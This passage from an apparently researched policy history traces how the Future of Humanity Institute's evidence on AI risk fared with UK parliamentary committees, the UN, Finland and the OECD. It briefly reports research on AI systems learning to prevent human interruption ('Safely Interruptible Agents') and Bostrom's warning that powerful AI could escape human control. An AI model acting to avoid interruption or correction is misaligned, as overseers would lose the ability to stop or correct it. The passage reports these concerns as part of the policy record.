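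### Where the evidence went

The committee published its report on 12 October 2016. Blackwood, the member who had questioned Cotton-Barratt most about long-term AI, had left the chair in July and so had no part in agreeing the final text.

The Science and Technology Committee cites him in six paragraphs of its chapter on ethical and legal issues, which is a lot for one of 12 witnesses, but the individual citations are less impressive. The committee credits him with the observation that nobody really knows how a machine beat the best human Go player, though he had attributed it to a member of the first panel. It names him, along with Microsoft's Dave Coplin, as one of several witnesses who wanted more transparency. It quotes him at some length on medical privacy, a subject on which he had admitted that he didn't know the details.

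His wording probably had most effect in a passage about Britain. Cotton-Barratt had told the MPs that the UK was "world-leading" in studying the long-term effects of AI and had "the intellectual leadership", and he gave FHI and CSER as examples. The committee quoted both phrases and borrowed them for its own conclusions, that the UK was world-leading in considering AI's implications and well placed to provide "global intellectual leadership". MPs would have needed little persuading to repeat this, because it complimented the country as well as his own institute.

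The chapter leaves out most of what was distinctive in his evidence, including the surveys of experts and his warning against assuming an upper limit on AI. Its discussion of autonomous weapons quotes Moyes repeatedly but does not mention the "bright line".

FHI's research also reached the report through a BBC News story. Citing the story, the committee mentions that Google DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to prevent it. The work was almost certainly *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. More than a hundred media articles mentioned the paper, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016). The committee didn't name FHI in this passage, and may not have known that the work came partly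 from the same institute as Cotton-Barratt.

Other organisations had more success with some requests that FHI hadn't made. In *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, the charity Involve asked the government to build public dialogue into its policymaking, and the committee recommended a wide-ranging programme of such dialogue. The table sets out the main proposals.

| Proposal | Did FHI ask for it? | Who else did? | What became of it |
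|---|---|---|---|
| A commission on AI | Yes, in writing | Price, Nesta and Future Advocacy, in various forms | Recommended as a standing body; never created in that form |
| Broad membership for those discussing AI governance | Yes | Dave Coplin of Microsoft | Recommended for the commission, with the public added and ministries left out |
| Regulatory bodies for AI | Yes, by the Oxford Martin School's account | Nelson, who expected a need for something like the Civil Aviation Authority | Not recommended; the committee thought sector-wide rules premature |
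| Rules that stay sound if AI improves radically | Yes | Price shared the concern but did not ask for this | Not taken up |
| More research on transparency and verification | Yes | Jennings and Nelson | Listed among issues to monitor |
| Research on aligning AI with human interests | Yes | Chris Green MP raised the problem | No recommendation in the ethics chapter |
| A line against machine decisions to kill | Tentatively | Article 36, far more firmly | Discussed, with no recommendation |
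| Public dialogue | Not among its known requests | Involve, Jennings and the Royal Academy of Engineering | Recommended alongside the commission |
| A leadership council for robotics | Not among its known requests | Buckingham; the government had already promised one | Recommended again |
| A national digital strategy | Not among its known requests | The committee itself, in three earlier reports | Recommended again; the government published one in March 2017 |

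### Who can claim the commission

The committee wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would study the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments" in AI, establish principles for its development and use, and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit its progress. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and engineers.

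Some of this is close to what FHI wanted. The emphasis on principles matches Cotton-Barratt's advice to prefer them to narrow recommendations, and a body that looks at potential developments could in theory have considered human-level AI. FHI's annual review says the committee referred to the written evidence "as part of its recommendation". This slightly overstates the connection, since the reference comes eight paragraphs before the recommendation, in a survey of various people's proposals.

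That survey is the main difficulty for any claim that the institute's advice made a difference. A footnote also credits Future Advocacy, a think tank, with the Warnock idea. Jennings had praised Warnock's work to the MPs as a model about half an hour before Cotton-Barratt spoke. In February 2016, a month before the inquiry opened, Nesta, a foundation that promotes innovation, had published a proposal for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution.

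The committee also had its own model, a Council of Data Ethics, which it had recommended in an earlier report on big data and which the government was setting up inside the Turing Institute. The AI commission was to sit there too and coordinate closely with the council. It seems to resemble the council more than Warnock's temporary inquiry. It was to be permanent, like Price's standing body, but lacked the exclusively long-term remit that he thought essential. If FHI had sent nothing, the committee would probably still have recommended something very similar. The wider network has a somewhat better claim to have influenced the recommendation, because Price's submission and the joint one both supported a similar approach, but Nesta's proposal came before either.

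### The government's response

On 21 October 2016, the Alan Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed commission. According to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the government's formal response appeared on 16 January 2017. This was about five weeks later than the two-month convention allows.

FHI wrote in its annual review that the government had announced in January 2017 that it intended to create the standing commission. FHI was describing its own achievements and didn't quote the government, so its account doesn't establish whether ministers had firmly committed to the commission or had only accepted the idea in principle. FHI also didn't claim that the government cited FHI's evidence as a reason.

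The government did not set up a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Turing Institute. If FHI's description was right, ministers accepted this recommendation but failed to carry it out. The committee had little chance to press them, because its inquiry formally ended on 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for a general election.

In November 2017 the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise it on data and AI. This was the closest it came to creating the commission, but the centre sat within a government department, which made it less independent than the MPs had wanted. Its remit also did not single out the long-term risks that had brought FHI to the inquiry. A House of Lords committee was also taking evidence on AI by then, so the Commons report is not the only possible cause of the government's decision.

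## The House of Lords Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017 to 2020

In June 2017 the House of Lords set up its own committee on AI. It received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses, compared with 67 and 12 for the Commons inquiry, so it was harder for any one adviser to stand out. FHI still had unusually good access. Its director, Bostrom, gave evidence in person at the first public hearing, where a peer read out part of FHI's written evidence. But the committee chose to write about the AI systems of the day, not the far more capable ones that FHI worried about.

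### The all-party meeting of July 2017

Bostrom had already spoken in Parliament that summer, on the evening of 19 July, at a joint meeting of two all-party parliamentary groups, one on AI and one on future generations. These groups are informal associations of MPs and peers who share an interest. The government doesn't have to respond to them, so speaking to one brings little beyond access. The astronomer Lord Rees, a co-founder of CSER, chaired the meeting, and Shahar Avin of CSER was one of the four speakers. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes the arguments in some detail.

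Edward Felten, a former White House technology official, expected AI to remain narrow, with each system good at one well-defined task such as driving or chess. He thought progress would be fairly steady, without an "intelligence explosion" in which machines quickly became far cleverer than people, so society would face a series of small shocks and could learn from each. He worried less about machines seizing control than about people building systems too complex and interconnected for anyone to understand or secure. He also expected people to use machines to attack and oppress each other, through autonomous weapons, cyber warfare and surveillance.

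Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, doubted an intelligence explosion for another reason. Computation takes time, space and energy, so intelligence has physical limits. Her main worries were inequality and the loss of local communities' political weight. She wanted people and companies to stay legally responsible for their AI products, because the justice system can deter humans but not machines. Those physical limits mean that any explosion must stop somewhere, but it could stop near the human level or far above it.

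Bostrom disagreed with both of them. He thought there was a very real chance that a general AI superior to people would emerge within a few decades. His evidence was deep learning, which lets a system learn from raw data, so that programmers no longer have to break a problem into parts and write rules for each one. He then set out three challenges for policymakers:

- **Control.** If nobody learned how to keep very powerful systems doing what people intended, he thought it virtually certain that they would harm humanity sooner or later. Research on the problem had far fewer resources than it needed.
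- **Coordination.** Companies and countries might start an arms race in AI, and humans have a long record of turning new technologies into weapons.
- **The treatment of machines.** Complex digital minds might deserve moral protection, as many animals do, and people who never asked the question could commit atrocities without knowing it.

Deep learning had certainly widened what AI could do, but that falls well short of showing that a superior general intelligence would arrive within decades, and Felten had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same progress. Bostrom's better argument was that the stakes were too high for even people who thought such a system unlikely to ignore it. Felten's plan to learn from small shocks doesn't answer this argument, because it works only if the shocks stay small. Beckstead and Ord had already pointed out that nobody can manage extinction by trial and error.

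Avin considered four things a government might try to regulate. He expected rules on algorithms to fail because ideas spread too easily. He thought hardware would be much easier to regulate, since a few countries hold most of the computing power, but governments knew very little about how it was used. Data was already a political subject. The fourth was talent, meaning the education and employment of AI researchers, which governments treated purely as a matter of economic growth.

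At least two members of the new Lords committee helped to run the all-party group on AI, one of the groups that hosted this discussion. When members declared their interests in October, Lord Clement-Jones, the committee's chairman, said he was the group's co-chair, and the Bishop of Oxford said he was its treasurer. No member declared a role in the group for future generations at that hearing. A third member, Viscount Ridley, declared that he had been flown to Mexico the year before to debate with Bostrom.

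It isn't clear whether Clement-Jones or the Bishop attended in July. These connections may partly explain why Bostrom was among the committee's first witnesses, but the committee would probably have known of him anyway, because he had written the best-known book on the dangers of AI.

### Eleven questions and six sides of paper

The House had appointed the committee on 29 June to consider "the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence", and asked it to report by 31 March 2018. The committee published its questions on the day of Bostrom's talk and set a deadline of 6 September for answers.

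The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017) has 11 questions. The first is about how AI would develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years, which left some room for a submission on human-level AI. The rest are mostly about public understanding, inequality, industry, data, transparency and the role of government. None is about catastrophe, and safety appears only in a list of ethical issues that respondents might wish to address. The committee wanted "pragmatic solutions", with practical examples where possible, on no more than six sides of A4. The request for practical examples did not suit FHI very well, because human-level AI did not yet exist.

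The committee published 200 items of evidence on 11 October, the day after its first hearing, as AI Business reported in *UK House of Lords AI Committee Releases Massive Bank of Statements* (2017). Members had already been reading the submissions for some time, and Ridley had picked out a passage from FHI's.

In that passage FHI suggested that the government could begin by committing itself to fostering AI research and development for the common good, which would signal the UK's leadership in AI governance. This was a much smaller request than the commission on AI that FHI and its allies had sought from the Commons committee, and ministers could have granted it in one sentence of a speech. It was an uncontroversial request that almost anyone could have made.

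CSER made its own submission, *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017), which Beard wrote with help from Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER and two researchers from elsewhere. They arranged the evidence around the committee's questions. In the first part, on who would benefit from AI, they argued that the distribution of the benefits mattered as well as their size. In the second, they presented catastrophic risk as an answer to the question about ethical implications. In the third, on regulation, they warned that government intervention could increase the risks as well as reduce them.

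This was a sensible way to get an unpopular subject into an inquiry whose questions didn't cover it. A peer who cared only about inequality would still find something useful on the first page. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also based in Cambridge, sent a further submission. Its director, Stephen Cave, was the main author and staff from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) contributed, according to CSER's *Lords AI Committee written evidence*. So the peers heard from three closely connected institutes, two of which had helped write each other's evidence or shared staff and collaborators.

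Others told the committee to ignore such worries. In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Wallace (2017) argued that there was little or no evidence for "hyperbolic fears" about AI, among which he listed human extinction, enslavement, cataclysmic job losses, loss of privacy, and bias. The committee did not fully accept this view and would take the last three seriously.

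### Bostrom, Hall and Wooldridge

Bostrom gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 10 October 2017, alongside the computer scientists Dame Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton and Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford. Hall was co-chairing a review of the AI industry for the government, but could not discuss its contents because it would not be published for a few days. The transcript is in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*.

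Clement-Jones first asked about the biggest opportunities and risks of the coming decade. Bostrom began with basic research, which he thought might shed light on the human brain, and with better search engines and advertising. He went on to self-driving cars, then surveillance, facial recognition in China and autonomous weapons. Hall said that "most of Nick's examples were pretty negative" and brought up healthcare. When Clement-Jones asked about the limits of AI, Bostrom said that current systems were good at recognising patterns but had very little common sense or real understanding of language, and that it was an open question how far the next decade would change this.

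Ridley, rather than Bostrom, brought up general AI, noting that Wooldridge's written evidence reported essentially no progress towards it. Wooldridge said that all the real advances of the last decade had been in narrow systems, which learn one task from huge numbers of examples. He described general AI as the dream of conscious machines that could hold a conversation like the one in the room. He said it was not in sight, but did not say it was impossible.

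Lord Giddens, a sociologist, asked whether the obstacle was one of logic. He had in mind the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle argued that a computer, like the man, handles symbols correctly without knowing what they mean. Wooldridge suggested that Bostrom would have something to say, and Clement-Jones told him to treat the session as a seminar.

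Bostrom replied that the objection fitted older AI better. In those programs the letter A might stand for "apple", and the computer could draw logical conclusions about A but couldn't recognise an apple. A modern system learns what apples look like from thousands of pictures, and a robot could also learn to pick them up. Its internal symbol is then connected to sight and movement. This is a reasonable reply to Giddens, who had said that a machine would have to be in the real world to master meaning. It would probably not satisfy Searle, who could say that pictures are just more symbols to the man in the room.

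Bostrom had been invited to speak at length about general AI to the committee that would write the report. He answered the philosophical point but did not mention that he thought general AI might arrive within decades. Wooldridge's judgement that it was not in sight therefore went unchallenged at the hearing.

Bostrom was the most cautious of the three about several near-term changes. Wooldridge thought that engineers had solved the technology for driverless cars and that they could plausibly be on motorways within five years. Bostrom said only that ten years might be enough to start seeing an impact. Hall expected most repetitive jobs to disappear within 10 to 20 years. Bostrom was not sure that AI would affect employment more over a decade than offshoring or online shopping would, and he recommended a general labour market policy rather than one aimed at AI.

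He was most specific about money. Asked whether the government was doing enough, he described Canada's AI strategy, which had 125 million Canadian dollars from the federal government, and the new Vector Institute, which had another 170 million from governments and about 30 companies. He said academics could earn half a million dollars a year in industry, so universities needed something better than business as usual. He thought Britain risked losing its lead if it did not treat AI as a national priority, as other countries were doing.

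This is rather different from his warning in July about countries seeking a geopolitical edge through AI. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because paying professors more is not an arms race, and a country with strong universities may have more influence over how others behave. But peers who heard only the October session could have concluded that FHI's director wanted Britain to race harder.

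He said that NHS records used once to train a company's algorithm might soon lose their value, since China had just put one or two million health records online for free. But a company that wanted to keep advising British patients would need continuing access to their data, he added, which gave the NHS a stronger bargaining position. He also suggested that better medical care might be worth more than getting the most revenue from the records.

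### What he said about the long term

Bostrom raised the risks of surveillance and autonomous weapons in his first answer, before anyone else did, but he said almost nothing about existential risk. Nobody at the hearing used the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence". Bostrom did not explain why powerful systems might be hard to control, which had been the first of his three challenges in July, and he gave no probabilities or dates for human-level AI. Cotton-Barratt had done both for the Commons committee.

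Bostrom came closest when the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics and regulation. Wooldridge opposed a general AI law and doubted that the field needed its own ethical guidelines. Bostrom agreed, but also raised "more radical visions of what will happen if one really succeeds". He thought it might not be too early to say how this could serve the common good, and to commit to a transition that would benefit all of humanity instead of one company or nation. In the same answer he said that this was not relevant to current systems and that he was not suggesting a law for next year. A listener who didn't know his work could have taken this as a general remark about fairness.

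Ridley then read out FHI's proposal and compared it to the Warnock report, which he believed had attracted scientists to Britain by settling the ethics early. He asked whether the country could "steal a march" in the same way. Bostrom said "not exactly", because he did not think anyone could work out all the ethics of AI and put them in place. He said Britain could instead "occupy the moral high ground", which would also attract researchers who wanted to work for responsible employers. He added that several leading academics in the field were based in Britain.

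Bostrom's answer is surprising because FHI had backed a request for a "Warnock-Style" commission only the year before. He was probably right that AI was changing too fast for one inquiry to settle its ethics, and he didn't reject the idea of a commission. But he didn't repeat FHI's most concrete proposal when Ridley gave him a friendly chance to do so, much as Cotton-Barratt had missed a similar chance in 2016.

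Wooldridge described a £20 drone carrying explosives, a camera and a tiny computer, which would fly around London and blow up near the first human being it recognised. He said that a good master's student could already write the software, and that countries might agree to restrict such weapons as they had restricted landmines.

Bostrom's restraint was partly due to the questions and the time available. Clement-Jones had asked about a single decade, the session had to end at 4.45, and the last two questions got about two minutes in total. Bostrom may also have judged that peers would trust him more if he sounded practical. If so, that was reasonable, but it meant the committee could cite its discussion with him without having heard his main argument.

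### Counting the references

The committee published its report on 16 April 2018. The number of references to FHI gives a rough idea of how the peers used its evidence. In the summary and the first 99 paragraphs, about a fifth of the report, the committee defined its subject, reviewed public fears about AI and began discussing data and transparency. If FHI's arguments affected the scope of the inquiry, they should appear in this part.

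The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence names FHI once in the opening of its report *AI in the UK* (2018). The report begins with an imagined day in the reader's life. The reader gets an email asking for bank details, apparently from their partner, and wonders how the spammers imitated the partner's style so well. A footnote cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report on how people might misuse AI, and lists FHI and CSER among its publishers.

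| Source | References in this part | How the committee used them |
|---|---|---|
| FHI's publications | 1 | Background, for the invented email |
| CSER's publications | 1, in the same footnote | Background |
| FHI's written evidence and Bostrom's testimony | 0 | Not used as evidence for a recommendation or as a view to reject |
| CSER's written evidence | 0 | The same |
| Wooldridge's written evidence | 3 | The lack of progress on general AI; the power of large technology firms; the need to understand decisions about loans and insurance |
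| The written evidence of Toby Walsh, an AI researcher | 4 | Public misunderstanding; distraction by remote threats; the advantages of firms with a lot of data |

In the chapters counted, the committee's report refers to FHI once, as background. It never cites FHI as evidence for a recommendation or as a view it set aside, and the same is true of CSER. The count excludes the list of witnesses and the later chapters, which cover criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, among other topics, and are more natural places to cite the malicious-use report.

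The single reference is to a publication that had appeared only weeks before the committee finished its report. In these pages, the committee credited neither FHI's written evidence nor the answers its director had given during an afternoon of questioning. It gave more credit to Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder. The committee twice cited an essay by Open Philanthropy researcher Luke Muehlhauser and said that he had argued "convincingly" about the history of AI forecasts.

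The committee also discussed one view without attributing it to anyone, so counting names misses it. In the summary, the committee wrote that it had considered "the prospects of superintelligent machines" but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Most readers would have associated superintelligent machines with Bostrom. If this counts as a reference to FHI's work, it belongs among the views the committee set aside.

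### Why the peers kept to the near term

The committee used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it stated otherwise, because narrow systems had made so much progress and were likely to have the greatest impact on people's lives, while there had been "little to no progress" on general AI. Its only source for the claim about general AI was Wooldridge's written evidence. Wooldridge was well qualified to make that claim after 25 years in the field, and Bostrom had sat next to him at the hearing without disagreeing.

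The history of AI also gave peers who knew it good reason to be careful about any forecast of dramatic progress, hopeful or frightening. In the 1960s some researchers had promised to solve machine intelligence "within a generation". In an official inquiry in 1973, Sir James Lighthill doubted that general-purpose AI would arrive in the twentieth century, or perhaps ever. Interest revived in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that followed rules taken from human specialists. By one estimate, over half of the 500 largest American companies were developing or maintaining them by the end of the decade. The systems were expensive and hard to update, and enthusiasm collapsed again. Britain's Alvey Programme spent £350 million on computing research over four years and failed in its main aim of making the country's IT firms more competitive.

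At a later hearing, on cybersecurity, Ridley recalled "pretty blood-curdling" presentations 10 or 15 years earlier warning that viruses would make computing impossible, which had not happened. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute agreed that there were lessons to learn, but gave some of the credit to government bodies and companies that had improved security. On his account, the forecasts may have failed partly because people acted on them, so their failure doesn't show that such warnings are safe to ignore.

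Several witnesses thought that talk of superintelligence did harm. The committee reported their view that Hollywood and the press had frightened the public and drawn attention away from more immediate problems. They feared a reaction like the one against genetically modified crops, when companies had failed to explain how consumers would benefit. Some witnesses who complained of unfair coverage, such as the online grocer Ocado, had a commercial interest in the public trusting AI. But the committee's sources for the point about distraction were the academics Walsh and John Naughton. It also heard from people who warned against encouraging the public to trust AI that would not deserve it.

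Perhaps the best reason is that much could be done about the problems of the day, and institutions already existed to do it. A handful of companies held enormous amounts of personal data. Some deep learning systems reached decisions that even their developers could not explain. The committee could respond to this with the precise proposal that regulators should have the power to insist on more transparent AI in safety-critical situations, even if it was less powerful or accurate. Nobody had given the committee an equally precise proposal about general AI. FHI had asked for a commitment to the common good, and its director had told the peers that no law was necessary yet.

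These are strong reasons for spending most of a nine-month inquiry on narrow AI, but weaker ones for setting general AI aside in the definitions. Slow progress in the past is some evidence about the future, but the committee also described how quickly deep learning had overtaken older methods after the mid-2000s. It didn't address the argument from July that a small chance of an extreme outcome might justify some preparation. It could have recommended, for example, a small research programme on controlling advanced systems without giving up any of its work on data and jobs. FHI shares the blame for this omission because it didn't press the point when it had the chance.

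### What happened to the nearest recommendations

Several things that FHI or Bostrom favoured did appear among the committee's conclusions. Other people had recommended nearly all of them as well.

| Advice from FHI or Bostrom | Who else favoured it? | The committee's position in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit the country to AI for the common good | Widely shared, in various words | The first of five ethical principles |
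| Lead other countries on ethics | The Commons committee in 2016 | Agreed, and proposed a global summit on norms |
| No general AI law for now | Wooldridge and the Royal Society | Agreed; existing regulators should deal with AI |
| Make public data available to researchers responsibly | Google, DeepMind and others | Recommended |
| Let industry share the cost of academic AI | Wooldridge also wanted more PhDs | Recommended a PhD scheme with private money |
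| Think now about AI that exceeds human ability | CSER wrote about catastrophic risk | Saw the real risks as more mundane |

FHI's best claim to have influenced the committee is the principle about the common good. The committee proposed that AI should be developed for the common good and benefit of humanity, which is close to both the passage that Ridley read out and Bostrom's answer about regulation. Both came before the proposal, and at least one member had noticed the wording.

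But the phrase is not distinctive, because people who write ethical principles often mention the common good. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 20% chance beforehand that the committee took the idea from FHI, and that it would have used these words 60% of the time if it did and 40% of the time if it did not. The match then raises the probability only to about 27%. Two months before FHI's submission was due, the committee's own call for evidence had asked how data could contribute to "the public good".

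The committee also recommended that funders require AI researchers to show how others might misuse their work. The malicious-use report had raised the same concern two months before the committee's report came out, but the idea had come up in the inquiry before either was published. On 28 November 2017, Lord Swinfen asked witnesses whether researchers needed to be more aware of possible misuse. FHI's evidence, which the committee had had since the autumn, could have prompted his question, but so could dozens of other submissions.

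The government responded to the report in 2018, and AI Standards Hub lists the response in *Official policy proposals and consultations*. Even if ministers had warmly endorsed the common good, this would have been weak evidence of influence, since it would have required nothing of them. Accepting the new powers for regulators would have been more significant, but FHI could not have claimed credit for it.

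The whole House debated the report on 19 November 2018, seven months after its publication. The motion was to "take note", which lets peers discuss a report without voting for or against its contents. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) records that Clement-Jones opened by thanking the members for an intensive nine months and "such a high degree of unanimity". The committee had set out to write a policy that every party could support, which probably limited what the report could say, since a warning about superintelligent machines would have been difficult to agree on.

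After the committee dissolved, the Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's other committees, reviewed what the government had done. According to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence* (2020), it published its findings on 18 December 2020. It wanted the government to coordinate its AI policy better, and it saw a clear consensus that ethical AI was the only sustainable way forward. It said the next task was to move from deciding on ethical principles to building them into real systems.

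In a sense, FHI's small request had succeeded completely. By 2020 hardly anyone in British politics opposed developing AI for the common good, and the Liaison Committee was already asking for something more demanding. The Lords did not debate the committee's findings for another 17 months, until 25 May 2022 (Hansard, 2022).

The effect of the committee's call for a global summit is harder to assess. The committee wanted Britain to bring together government-sponsored AI organisations from leading countries to agree on norms. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but this was five years later, under a different prime minister, and after chatbots had made AI a subject of everyday conversation. It is therefore doubtful that the recommendation led to the summit. FHI can claim even less credit, since a summit was the committee's way of achieving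 international leadership, and the passage that Ridley read out asked only for a national commitment.

The Lords have kept roughly to their 2018 priorities. In a later inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots, another Lords committee concluded that existential risk "should not distract policymakers from immediate priorities", as quoted in techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The same summary mentions a need for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models, so the committee was not dismissing serious danger.

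Ministers have moved further. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told a peer that general AI and superintelligence were uncertain but that the government must take the possibility seriously. Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is much closer to what Bostrom told the all-party groups than to anything the Lords committee wrote. But it came eight years later, after AI systems had improved greatly and many other people had made the same case, so his evidence to the committee can have contributed very little to the change.

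## The United Nations, the OECD and United States bodies, 2015 to 2020

FHI's contacts abroad are less well documented than its evidence to Parliament. No government had to reply in writing when FHI staff spoke at a United Nations meeting, ran workshops for a Finnish ministry or testified to an American commission. Outsiders can usually find out who the hosts were and what FHI told them, but seldom what the hosts did with the advice.

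### A side event in New York

Bostrom spoke at UN headquarters in New York on 7 October 2015, at a side event that Georgia's mission organised with the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). A side event is a meeting that a country's mission or a UN agency holds alongside official business, and it takes no decisions for the UN. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) puts the attendance at 130 people from more than 65 countries.

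Most of the event was about how countries should plan for accidents and attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Georgia had been the first country to adopt a national plan of this kind with UNICRI's support, and wanted to help others do the same. UNICRI added a briefing on AI and robotics to make delegates more aware of what the technology could do. Its most specific worry was that terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver dangerous materials.

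UNICRI's account doesn't name the speakers at this briefing, but according to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom led it with Max Tegmark, a physicist from the Future of Life Institute. According to Tegmark's *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015), his own talk begins almost one hour and 55 minutes into the video and Bostrom's begins 20 minutes later, so delegates heard about AI only after a good deal of other business. Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) describes the setting, although the headline mentions only a "UN meeting".

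UNICRI kept working on the subject. Its *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) describes a similar briefing on 30 November for delegates to a conference in The Hague on the chemical weapons treaty. A year later UNICRI had a Centre on AI and Robotics, which was meant to give policymakers better information about both. UNICRI (2016) listed the Bostrom and Tegmark briefing among its activities in slides about the centre.

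UNICRI already had what it called a new programme on the security implications of AI when it announced the aims of the October briefing, so the programme probably led to Bostrom's invitation. His talk may still have helped to create the centre, since a well-known speaker can make a new programme look worthwhile to the diplomats whose support it needs, but nobody at UNICRI is on record as saying so.

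UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, told the meeting that no country could be safe in isolation. Her point resembles Beckstead and Ord's argument that protection from extinction is a global public good, but almost anyone who works on international crime would say the same, and she was talking about all the threats on the agenda.

### A report for Finland's foreign ministry

Finland's foreign ministry also paid for work on existential risk by the Global Priorities Project, which FHI helped to run. In February 2016 the project brought 20 academics and policymakers from Britain, the United States, Germany, Finland and Sweden to Oxford for two days. According to FHI, they proposed more than 140 objectives for the next five to ten years and ranked them by how much good they would do and how easy they would be to achieve. Researchers from FHI and the Global Priorities Project had already chosen most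 of the broader goals these objectives were meant to serve.

The experts ranked three ideas highest: side events on existential risk at conferences such as Davos, a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, and international planning for engineered pandemics. Their support for side events is slightly odd, since Bostrom had spoken at one only four months earlier with little visible result. But side events are cheap, and a single well-funded group can organise them without anyone's permission.

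FHI staff later attended a full-day workshop with Finnish government agencies in Helsinki. FHI reported that they also had meetings at the Office of the President and with officials responsible for policy planning and arms control. These contacts were better than those FHI had in most countries, and Finland funded the work that led to them.

The final report, Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), had six authors, including Owen Cotton-Barratt and FHI's Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They drew on three workshops and advice from over 50 researchers and policymakers. They launched it at the Finnish Embassy in London, according to Oxford University's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017), and made three main proposals:

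- **Geoengineering.** Governments should develop rules for research into cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight.
- **Engineered pandemics.** International bodies should plan for diseases that someone has designed to be worse than natural ones, and should rehearse their response.
- **Attention.** Diplomats and international organisations should do more to build support for reducing existential risk in general.

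None of these is specific to AI, which gets four paragraphs in the survey of risks. The six authors cite Müller and Bostrom's survey for an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. Beckstead and Ord, who used only the answers of the most-cited researchers, had given 2050. The six authors share some of Beckstead and Ord's doubts about the survey, but think the possibility of superintelligence should be taken seriously. Superintelligence might upset the balance of power between countries, help people to build other dangerous technologies, or cause grave harm by accident.

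There was probably no AI proposal because nobody knew what to ask for. According to the paper, when people understand a risk poorly, it often makes more sense to fund research and raise awareness than to act on the risk directly. The risks of advanced AI were poorly understood in 2017, so a foreign ministry willing to pay for FHI's advice got more detailed suggestions about sunlight and disease than about AI, the subject FHI was best known for.

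The proposal about attention included several options. The General Assembly could pass a resolution on human extinction. Colleges that train diplomats could add a day on existential risk, and the authors had already taught a session at one in Geneva. The UN could also set up an Office of Existential Risk Reduction, perhaps starting as a team inside one of its disaster agencies. The authors considered making it a crime against humanity to recklessly expose the world to extinction, but did not recommend this, because amending the treaty behind the International Criminal Court would be difficult and several important countries had never ratified it.

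They thought it entirely possible that all their ideas for building attention could succeed and still lead to no tangible results. Even a modest ban on blinding laser weapons had taken 12 years to come into force after a country first raised it. They also warned that a weak UN office could make things worse by letting other agencies assume that somebody else was dealing with the problem. They still argued that the effort could be worthwhile if it persuaded just one senior person to devote a career to the problem.

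This last argument is reasonable, but it makes the proposal almost impossible to test, since an outsider would probably never hear of the senior person. A later UN declaration about future generations would be weak evidence too. By the authors' own account, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had issued one in 1997, and the Secretary-General's office had considered a High Commissioner for Future Generations in 2013.

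Finland gave FHI repeated access, money and the use of an embassy for the launch. FHI's accounts of the project mention no Finnish decision that resulted from it. Finland was an unusually receptive audience because its parliament already had a committee responsible for the future, so the ministry may have commissioned the work because it already agreed with much of it.

### The OECD's experts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. The Principles are not legally binding, but governments negotiated and approved the text, so influencing it would be a bigger achievement for an adviser than taking part in a side event.

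*AI at the OECD* (Wyckoff, 2019) traces the OECD's AI principles to a meeting of G7 ministers in Japan in April 2016, followed by an OECD conference on AI in October 2017. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on the digital economy agreed to form an expert group to work out what the principles should cover. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 (OECD, 2024). It proposed five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding, skills and international cooperation. It also worked out a common definition of an AI system and described the stages in a system's life. Its work informed the draft that ministers adopted on 22 May 2019.

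In its published list of contributors to the group, the OECD credits 55 members, nine other contributors and eight people who helped the subgroups. None is from FHI, any other part of Oxford, or CSER. Most members represented governments, while others spoke for business, trade unions or civil society. The UK's member was a civil servant from its Office for Artificial Intelligence. The OECD itself invited 13 further experts, filling the places an academic institute might have hoped for with people from Harvard, MIT, OpenAI and DeepMind, among others.

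FHI's ideas could have reached the group indirectly. Jack Clark of OpenAI, one of the invited experts, had written the 2018 report on the malicious use of AI with several people from FHI. But Clark also had his own views, and the list doesn't show what he argued for. FHI staff could also have commented on a draft without joining the group.

Without a record of such comments, the text of the principles cannot show whether FHI influenced them. They call for AI that people can trust, as did FHI and most of the companies and governments involved. The OECD later set up a permanent network of AI experts, which first met in early 2020, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). Ministers had adopted the principles months earlier, so even if someone from FHI belonged to the network, their work there could not have shaped the original text.

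### The White House in 2016

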